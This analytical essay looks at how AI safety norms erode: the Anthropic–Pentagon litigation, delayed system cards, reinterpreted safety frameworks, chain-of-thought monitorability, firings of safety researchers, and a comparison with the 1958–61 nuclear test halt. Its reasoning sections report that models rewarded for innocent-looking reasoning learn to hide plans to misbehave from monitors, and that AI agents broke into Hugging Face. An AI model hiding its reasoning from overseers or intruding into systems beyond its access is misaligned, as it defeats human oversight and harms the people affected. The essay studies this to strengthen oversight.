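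Anthropic argued it could not switch off a model that the department was already using. The majority answered that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the department could not rely on AI "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at people who subvert products by deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

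The difference between the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But both courts also considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and reached opposite conclusions from largely the same events. Lin found that the public criticism had been a substantial motive. The appeals court found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

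On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company said that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A few days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

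The department began moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic before the outcome was known. Its technology chief said in September that 90% of that work had already moved (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

### Which side broke an unwritten limit?

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but nobody elected Anthropic. If commanders must check a lawful order against a supplier's terms, the supplier shares in the decision. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the department call them in real time to request an exception. "Mass surveillance" also has no agreed definition, so each supplier could define it differently. The department would keep needing new models, which Anthropic would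 train as it saw fit. Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing that AI three months later "will be totally different" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). And if the department had only stopped buying Claude, the model could have remained in systems that contractors were building for the department.

Anthropic's case rests on consent, because the department had accepted the two limits when it began using Claude. Software companies routinely restrict what customers may do with their products, and Anthropic was well placed to know where its model was likely to fail. It claimed no say over particular operations, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports the company's lawyer arguing that a customer that dislikes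 the terms can decline to buy. A seller has little freedom to refuse, however, if the customer can respond by destroying the seller's other business. The executive branch also often interprets the limits on its own surveillance in secret, so a promise to stay within the law may restrain it less than it appears to.

Someone could accept both arguments, because they are mostly about different questions. The government's argument supports choosing another supplier, and perhaps also removing Claude from contractors' military work. Anthropic's argument is against punishment beyond that.

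Anthropic does not seem to have violated a settled expectation by keeping terms the department had already accepted. The department had worked under the two limits for about two years and, according to the California court, had identified no supply-chain risk before March 2026. The government could argue that Anthropic broke an unwritten limit first, citing a custom that arms makers do not tell the armed forces how to use their products. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

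The government broke with custom when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials more typically apply that label to companies they suspect of ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). They could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, an alternative that Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* also raises. Hardball breaks a custom but stays within the law, so the exclusion under the 2018 statute was hardball, as long as the appeals ruling stands. The ban on all business with contractors was worse than hardball, because Lin held that it was unlawful.

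A defender of the government could reply that no custom yet existed for a product that its maker keeps retraining and that an army may come to depend on. That is a fair argument for rejecting Anthropic's terms, but a weaker one for the threats, because Hegseth proposed both to ban Claude as dangerous and to commandeer it as essential.

Future administrations will inherit this power. Under the appeals court's reading, a president who disliked Elon Musk could exclude xAI's Grok without showing any bad motive, if xAI enforced a limit the department considered unreasonable. The spiral could continue this way, with one party's officials using the precedent against companies they associate with the other.

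### The price of holding back

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the agreement. It said its revenue from defense contractors and related clients would fall by 50% to 100%. More than a hundred business customers asked what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

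Anthropic probably lost much less than it feared, because Lin blocked the broadest measures after four weeks. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company defied the Pentagon, Axios reported. By April, the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, and that month Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. But after the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* quoted lawyers who advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A smaller developer, or one that relied more on government work, might not have survived long enough to win in court. Other developers have to decide whether to refuse before they know how a judge will rule, so the size of the threat matters more to them than what Anthropic eventually lost.

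The assurance game shows how such a threat can spread. In the version where joint restraint is worth 4 and holding back alone is worth 0, a company holds back if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do so. Suppose the government's punishment lowers the payoff from holding back alone to −3 and leaves the others unchanged. The company now holds back only if

4q − 3(1 − q) ≥ q + 2

which means that q, the chance that the rival also holds back, must be at least five-sixths. With three rivals who decide independently, each would have to be about 94% likely to hold back, compared with 87% before.

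The threat of blacklisting works only if some other leading developer is willing to sell to the government. The government could not have blacklisted all of them and still had the best models, so each company would have lost far less by refusing jointly than by refusing alone. But an agreement to refuse could violate antitrust law.

Some of the rivals' staff wanted the norm to hold. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief for Anthropic in the appeals court. So did former heads of the armed services and 149 former judges. Google's staff had stopped the company's work on Maven in 2018, but OpenAI took the contract in 2026 despite the employees' objections.

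### What became of the limits in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI said that its agreement with the department also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But it had accepted use for "all lawful purposes", and the wording it published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department can rewrite its own policy, which currently requires "appropriate" human judgment but does not require a person to approve every strike. A weapon that selects its own targets could therefore comply with OpenAI's clause and still violate Anthropic's.

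Axios reported that critics complained OpenAI's agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Within days, OpenAI amended it to prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys. This came much closer to Anthropic's position, though the word "deliberate" means the amendment does not rule out accidental collection of Americans' data.

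Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". But OpenAI may have been better able to notice a breach, because it said it would run the models on its own cloud servers, with its own filters and with security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic's limits were stricter, but it had to trust the department to observe them. If a supplier cannot check whether the military follows a strict rule, a looser rule that it can check may restrain the military more.

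The appeals ruling makes such safeguards riskier to enforce. If the ability to deny a function makes a supplier a risk, a supplier whose filters can block requests qualifies at least as clearly as Anthropic did. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. OpenAI's clauses are therefore most secure when the department does not want to do what they forbid.

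The norm survived in a weaker form. Google once turned down a whole category of work on its own authority. Under clauses that refer to existing law and policy, the government decides much of what the limit means, so more of the restraint now has to come from the government.

Pozen's remedy would take the decision away from both the department and the developer. Congress could define by statute how much human control an autonomous weapon needs and which surveillance of Americans is prohibited. The department could then accept those limits without giving a supplier a veto, and a developer could sell to it without relying on each new secretary's view of what is lawful.

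## Gradual erosion through delay, exceptions and new readings

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved a deadline, a public refusal and two lawsuits, which made it obvious that a limit was at stake. A norm can also weaken while everyone says they are keeping it. A company might publish one safety report three weeks late, call its next launch a preview, and then decide that the model after that is too minor to need a report. Each step has an excuse, but together they leave little of the rule in force.

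### Destroyed, decomposed or displaced

*How Constitutional Norms Break Down* (Chafetz and Pozen, 2018) describes three ways in which an unwritten rule of government can end. Politicians destroy a norm when they flout it openly and it stops working, as Franklin Roosevelt did to the two-term custom. They decompose a norm when they keep reinterpreting it while claiming to comply, which gradually removes most of its force. Lawmakers displace a norm when they turn it into law, often because they fear it is failing.

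Norms usually break down through decomposition, because a politician who expects to be punished for breaking a norm will describe the breach as normal practice. US senators once kept the filibuster as a last resort. By the early 2000s they used or threatened it routinely, while both parties still denounced its "excessive" use. The old norm eroded without any senator abolishing it, as many of them decided that one more filibuster would not be excessive.

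A new reading can change what a norm requires, whom it binds or when someone may override it. AI companies have done all three with their safety frameworks. The escape clauses that excuse a company if its rivals are careless are override conditions. For the other two, Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives examples collected by the Midas Project, a watchdog group:

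- In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
- In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said that the limit did not apply to a model for coding.

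Chafetz and Pozen conclude that people who value a norm may have more to fear from new readings of it than from open defiance. A politician who flouts a norm attracts attention and has to justify the breach, and opponents can organize. Quiet revision seldom leads to any of this. They add that flouting can also succeed, especially in a polarized country, and that their argument assumes working elections, a strong press and power spread across several institutions. In the AI field, the press is strong and power is somewhat dispersed, but there are no elections.

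### Disputes about application and disputes about validity

Not every argument over a norm harms it. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013), a study of norms between states, distinguishes two kinds of dispute. In a dispute about application, people ask whether the rule covers a particular case and what it demands there. Nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, so such disputes are normal, and they often make the rule clearer. In a dispute about validity, people ask whether anyone should follow the rule at all.

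Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect a norm to erode when the argument turns to whether the norm is valid at all and is never resolved. The clearest symptom is that breaches become widespread and people stop calling them breaches. A breach that other states condemn, or that the offender defends as a special exception, can even strengthen the norm. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later book from the same research, compared six norms, including those on torture and the slave trade, and reached a similar conclusion.

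This seems to conflict with Chafetz and Pozen, who worry most about people who accept a norm but reinterpret it. The two views are compatible because the effect of a new reading depends on how others respond. A dispute that ends in a clearer rule does some good, but if nobody objects, the company that proposed the reading has changed the rule by itself.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also expect vague norms that demand action to cause more disputes about application than precise norms that only forbid something. As they would predict, the vague demand to "publish a safety report with each important model" has caused more quarrels over what counts than the fairly precise prohibition "do not score a model's written reasoning during training."

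### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to explain how an organization can lower its own standards without anyone deciding to. People depart from a safety standard, nothing visibly goes wrong, and they come to treat the departure as normal. Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had recorded damage to the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that the cold could make the seals fail. They were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, although NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe.

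A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38%. Even with a 12% risk, such a run would have happened about one time in 20. A developer with ten uneventful releases has less evidence than NASA had, especially since each release was a different model.

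Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September, apply the idea to AI companies. They identify four mechanisms in *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes:

- **Production pressure**, which makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- **False assurance from past success**, as with the seals.
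- **Structural secrecy**, in which divisions within an organization keep warnings from the people who could act on them.
- **Weakening oversight**, as when Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

Barkett and colleagues see all four in AI companies, which race one another, treat uneventful launches as proof of safety, separate safety teams from product teams, and write and judge their own safety policies. But they call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical". They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them well, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. A company that drifted for decades without an accident would not be in the sample. They also concede that resignations and revised policies would look much the same if the companies were learning rather than drifting, and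 that AI developers are more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were.

### System cards at release

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. In July, the companies that signed the White House commitments promised reports on significant new models. By 2024, people expected a system card with any major American release. The table gives the delay between release and card for several models since then.

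| Release | Delay before the card | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | None | |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 87 days | A card would follow |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 22 days | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | No separate card | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 42 days | None in public |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (February 2026) | 7 days, if it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro | The older model's tests applied |
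| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | None | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None | |

GPT-4o's card was the first to be long delayed, but the argument over late cards came a year later. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and said it would publish a card when the model left its experimental stage. It published a six-page card in April, which critics found thin. Google had narrowed its definition of a release to exclude experimental models, even those open to the public. OpenAI narrowed the set of models that need a card, leaving out GPT-4.1. It had a reasonable case, since its o3 model was more capable, but OpenAI alone made that judgment.

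xAI released Grok 4 with neither a card nor a public reason, though Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticized xAI by name. This is punishment by peers, which Axelrod's definition of a norm requires, although both critics worked for companies that competed with xAI. A card followed in August.

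These cases fit Chafetz and Pozen's prediction fairly well. The most blatant omission drew sharp criticism from rivals' staff and ended when the developer published a card. OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1, which it had defined as outside the custom, though it did put some of the model's test results on a public web page in May. But three cases are weak evidence, and Google's milder lapse also drew a protest from 60 British lawmakers, months after its card had appeared.

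Google also reinterpreted a commitment in 2026. Its framework calls for new evaluations after a material improvement. On February 12 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems, and the update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that the older evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, from which Gallagher infers that the public had been using a new model all along.

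Otherwise, practice in 2026 looks healthier than in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives the model's release date and a public list of corrections, the first made two days later. OpenAI (2026) also kept a dated list of corrections to Astra's card. It had also started reporting how well a model can deliberately control its written reasoning, an ability that could help it hide something from a monitor. The Decoder reported that the first model with this measure, GPT-5.4 Thinking, controlled its reasoning in 0.3% of cases at a length of 10,000 characters.

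Law probably explains part of the recovery, because SB 53's requirement to publish risk summaries took effect in January 2026. In Chafetz and Pozen's terms, companies decomposed the custom in 2024 and 2025, and California then displaced part of it with law. The statute covers only frontier models, so OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model could be made again as a legal argument.

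### Reasoning that people can read

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other models can read those steps to catch a plan to cheat. When OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it said it did not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users. OpenAI's researchers showed in March 2025 that if training rewards innocent-looking reasoning, a model can learn to hide its plan to misbehave and still carry it out. Such training came to draw strong disapproval, and Zvi Mowshowitz treated it as close to taboo in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

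In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. They asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, report the results in system cards, and consider them in decisions about training and release. They also warned that this readability could be lost if developers scored the reasoning or built models that do more of their thinking without words.

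The norm never bound every developer equally. In late 2025, OpenAI said it did not train against its models' reasoning, Anthropic had said so only for particular models, and Google DeepMind and xAI had said nothing either way.

Anthropic's lapses began before the joint paper. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three:

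- Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to the system that scores behavior in training. It apparently had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this.
- A technical error did the same to fewer than one in 10,000 samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.
- Another error affected about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, and also reached Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

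Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 7, 2026) disclosed the third lapse. Redwood Research thought a few hours of checking would have caught it. If 8% of episodes have the fault, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one faulty episode. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the earlier, rarer error. Redwood added that Anthropic had not made protecting readable reasoning a top priority because its safety case did not rely heavily on it.

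Redwood also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built an automated detector and found that it too had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models as affected. The company found no clear loss of readability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its policy. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis.

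These lapses do not yet amount to erosion. In *Constitutional Norms*, the legal philosopher Gerald Postema separates people who depart from a norm without challenging it from those who want to reform it and those who want to destroy it. Both companies belong in the first group, and both called their lapses failures. As with the shuttle's seals, the faults recurred without visible harm, but NASA's engineers knew about the damage and accepted it, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not know about their errors at the time. Normalization would begin if a company found the next such error before release and decided it no longer mattered.

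GPT-6 Astra is a harder case because OpenAI acted knowingly. Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly and so does part of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers were alarmed. Jakub Pachocki and others at OpenAI replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's card as reporting a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people can monitor its reasoning.

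Using recurrent depth does not break OpenAI's rule against scoring the chain of thought, but the rule was meant to keep reasoning readable, and Astra's reasoning is less readable. This is decomposition, though unusually open, since OpenAI measured the loss and published it. If the technique makes models stronger, each rival has a reason to adopt it and can cite Astra as a precedent.

Outside researchers used written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and one told Gizmodo that not having it "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

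Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide the total loss. If every generation kept 85% of its predecessor's readability, each model's card would show a modest decline, but after four generations 52% of the original would remain. A developer could prevent this by measuring every model against the same baseline and stating in advance the lowest level it would accept.

### Frank talk with outside evaluators

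The third custom is the least formal. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI let the evaluators who later became METR test the model. Since then, evaluators have moved from testing models to reviewing companies' arguments about risk. To do this, they need company staff to tell them what the documents leave out. Redwood credited METR and Anthropic with clearing up the confusion over Opus 4's training, and it drew on discussions with OpenAI employees when it reviewed that company's grading errors.

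An early exception came in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about safety measures that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI disputed his broader account. The dispute was over much the same boundary, although the recipients were not formal evaluators.

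On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the joint paper on readable reasoning while working elsewhere. The Associated Press reported both sides. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

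If OpenAI is right, it enforced an existing rule, and the case is at most a dispute about how the custom applies, since a company can welcome evaluators and still forbid staff to send them certain secrets. If the researchers are right, the company has kept the custom in name while narrowing what employees may safely say. Both accounts can be partly true, because a person can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know.

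Outsiders could judge better if they knew what the policy said, whether METR had agreed to keep such information confidential, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar messages before. Without those facts, other employees face the kind of ambiguous act that Ingham describes, and may not know which colleagues would support them. Whoever was right, the custom weakens because cautious engineers who can't tell what is allowed will say less.

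No rival developer is publicly known to have changed its rules in response to the dismissals. They came four weeks after Altman said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators, so the company was extending formal access while its staff had new reason to fear informal contact. Embedded evaluators can ask to see a document, but they may not know it exists unless somebody tells them. METR could look for a chilling effect by comparing how often employees at each company volunteered information before and after October.

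### When breaking a norm is progress

In *Democracy is Norm Erosion* (2018), the political theorist Corey Robin argues that people who make such complaints mistake stability for democracy. His main example is slavery. Levitsky and Ziblatt had written that polarization undermined democratic norms in the 1850s, and blamed Southern Democrats for treating the new Republican Party as an existential threat. Robin replies that the Southerners were right about the threat, because Republicans did mean to destroy slavery, and that more forbearance would have prolonged it. He therefore judges each norm by whether it serves democracy, which he sees as "a permanent project of norm erosion".

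Robin is right that a norm's age tells us little about its value, and Chafetz and Pozen quote him with approval. His argument is relevant to deciding which norms to defend, but it does not show that erosion is harmless. People who break norms for a good cause can't choose which norms their opponents will break next.

AI safety advocates have also broken norms. OpenAI broke the research custom of publishing when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and frank contact with evaluators conflicts with the older expectation that employees keep a company's secrets. By Robin's standard, judging the October dismissals means deciding whether candor with evaluators or company secrecy better protects the public. Someone who thinks evaluators are the main check on a dangerous technology will favor disclosure, while someone who fears that rivals or foreign states will obtain the secrets may not.

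### Does the decline lie in the eye of the observer?

Another objection is that the decline may be partly an illusion. Most evidence of global democratic backsliding comes from experts who score countries on questions such as whether an election was free and fair. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), looked instead at facts that need little judgment. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. Governments had jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but fewer journalists had been killed. Little and Meng found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade, and suspect that gloomy news had led the experts to score more harshly. They accept that some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, had backslid, and that leaders might be using subtler methods that their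 indicators miss.

Researchers connected with V-Dem, the largest project of this kind, tested the suspicion on their own coders. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 of them, 88% of whom thought that global democracy had declined. Half were asked about the world before they rated the trend in their own country, which should have lowered their ratings if pessimism about the world affects how coders see their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, this half gave their country's trend 0.31 and the other half gave it 0.35, a difference that chance could easily explain. The same prompt did lower their ratings of how local restaurants were changing, from 0.71 to 0.63.

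This weakens Little and Meng's explanation but does not rule it out. The data are compatible with an effect as large as 0.11. More importantly, one survey question can't reproduce the ten years of bad news that might slowly have changed the experts' standards.

Claims about AI norms rest on far fewer observers, mostly watchdogs, journalists and safety researchers, many of whom expect companies to cut corners. The table of system cards shows why simple counts help. Its longest delay was in 2024, before late cards drew complaints, and two of the most important releases of 2026 had no delay. Someone who followed only the complaints would have dated the decline a year too late and might have missed the recovery. But a count of days doesn't distinguish a six-page card from a 200-page one, so it has the same limitation as Little and Meng's election results.

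### Telling erosion from sensible revision

Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the dates of policy changes with those of other events. A company that is learning should revise its rules after new information about safety, while one that is drifting should revise them after a competitor's move. The dates alone are weak evidence, because competitors act so often. If rivals release an important model at random times, every three weeks on average, about three-quarters of all revisions will fall within 30 days after a release just by chance. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because over many revisions a company that is learning should tighten some rules as well as loosen others.

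For a single change, four further questions help:

- Did the company announce the change before it benefited from it? Anthropic dropped its promise to pause openly and gave reasons. OpenAI explained why GPT-4.1 needed no card only around the time it released the model.
- Does the new rule still do the old one's job? A longer interval between tests may, if the tests improve. A ban on scoring reasoning does not, if the reasoning moves somewhere nobody can read it.
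- Would the company accept the same reading from a competitor? Google could hardly have objected if xAI had called Grok 4 experimental.
- Do people still call the old conduct a breach? With accidental scoring they do, and the companies say so first.

The answers can conflict. OpenAI disclosed Astra's loss of readability on the day it began the rollout, which counts in its favor, but it offered no substitute for the reasoning that people can no longer read. If the next card reports another decline and OpenAI again treats it as no obstacle to release, sensible revision will be a much less plausible explanation.

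## Restraint between states

When a developer weakens a safety promise, a legislature can pass a law and a prosecutor can bring a case, but governments have no such authority above them. Although a treaty is binding in international law, no court can force a nuclear power to obey it, so treaties and unwritten limits both depend on what each state expects the others to do.

States also keep more secrets than companies do. An engineer who tells a journalist about an unreleased model may lose their job, while an official who reveals a classified program may go to prison. A state that thinks a rival has cheated can respond with sanctions, sabotage or war, so a mistaken accusation is far more dangerous between states than between companies.

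States have some advantages over developers. Antitrust law doesn't stop states from agreeing to slow down, and there are fewer of them. In the assurance game, it is easier to hold back with one rival than with four. If Washington and Beijing each kept firm control of their own developers, the race would mostly be between two players.

### The halt to nuclear testing, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and probably contributed to one man's death. Protests spread, and President Eisenhower, worried about his country's image, told his advisers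 that year that people thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. It had just finished a large series and the Americans were about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little and embarrassed Washington. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect a secret test. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could pick up atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

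In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, issued the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed their finding that supervising a test ban was technically possible, especially because the Soviet experts agreed with it. He offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union tested again. All three powers then hurried to finish more tests before the talks opened on October 31.

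The halt in nuclear testing almost failed in its first week, because the Soviet Union set off two more explosions. Eisenhower (1958) announced the explosions on November 7 in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. He said they released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off on testing for the time being anyway. The Soviet tests then stopped. If the United States had followed the harsh strategy in the repeated game, where one breach ends cooperation forever, there would have been no halt.

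Each government announced its own halt to nuclear testing, with its own conditions and dates, and no joint document set out the terms. In August 1959 the United States extended its halt to the end of the year, and Britain did the same. The next day, the Soviet Union announced that it would not test until another country did. As Time magazine pointed out, the Americans had to either accept the propaganda loss of testing first or leave the halt in place.

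Some Americans wanted the United States to resume nuclear testing before the Soviet Union did. Time reported that around the halt's first anniversary, Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York said on television that the country could not risk falling behind and should test underground. On December 29, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the American promise not to test would lapse in two days. "We consider ourselves free to resume," he said, but he promised to give notice first, which was the only American commitment left from January 1960.

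He also said that "laboratory-type experimentation" would go on. During the halt, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory carried out about 35 experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, each less than the equivalent of half a pound of explosive. Whether these experiments counted as tests depends on the definition of a test. They stayed secret for years, so the Soviet Union had no chance to dispute the American definition.

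France had never joined the halt in nuclear testing. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet negotiators complained, reasonably, that the United States and Britain could observe the halt and still benefit from their French ally's results. But the Soviet Union did not resume testing until a year and a half after the first French test.

Meanwhile, the talks came close to succeeding. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which the three powers would suspend voluntarily. They hoped their leaders would settle the number of inspections and the length of the voluntary suspension at a summit in Paris in May. On May 1, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

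In July 1961, during a crisis with the United States over West Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume. He announced this publicly at the end of August, and the first explosion followed on September 1. President Kennedy ordered underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the next spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

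### What held the halt and what broke it

The halt in nuclear testing lasted 34 months, and for the last 20 the United States was no longer bound by any promise not to test. The halt survived because atmospheric tests were easy to detect and widely hated, so whoever resumed first would take the blame. Each side had also just tested heavily and had less to learn from another round. Negotiations gave both governments a reason to wait, at least until the U-2 affair made an agreement unlikely.

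French nuclear tests gave Moscow an excuse to resume testing, but the Berlin crisis explains the timing better. Khrushchev was under pressure from his own military and wanted to look strong. He had also prepared in secret, so the Soviet Union began a long series of tests before the Americans were ready to match it. Anyone could detect the explosions, but not the weeks of preparation before them, which is the detection lag in the repeated game. In 1962 Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

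Disagreement over inspection also kept the three powers from banning every test. American planners usually asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to check about a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The table gives the chance that inspectors choosing tremors at random would visit the site of at least one secret test.

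| Inspections a year | One secret test | Five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (usual American figure) | 20% | 67% |
| 5 (the fewest Kennedy would consider) | 5% | 23% |
| 3 (usual Soviet limit) | 3% | 14% |

Real inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so their odds would have been better than this. But with three visits a year, a state that cheated carefully still had a good chance of escaping detection.

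Besides wanting to hide tests, Khrushchev objected to inspection because, as he later wrote, inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A state that is behind may refuse inspection for this reason even if it means to comply. A similar problem arises in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, where teams cut safety further when they know how close the race is.

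After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, they settled for a treaty that needed no inspectors. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. Underground testing, which the treaty allowed, became routine. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward, but the three original signatories stopped.

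Training an AI model, like testing a nuclear weapon underground, is hard for other states to detect. Satellites can spot a large data center and measure its heat, but satellite images don't show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. A rival state could easily check a limit on public releases, but that limit wouldn't cover the internal use that worries many researchers most.

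### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It is the clearest limit on AI that the two countries share. Neither gave up much by agreeing to it, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. The commitment could become harder to keep if faster attacks leave leaders less time to decide, and neither side can check the other's compliance.

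The Trump administration and the Chinese government agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued such talks for what they could reveal about China's progress and weak points. That is a good reason for Washington to talk, but it may make Beijing more guarded.

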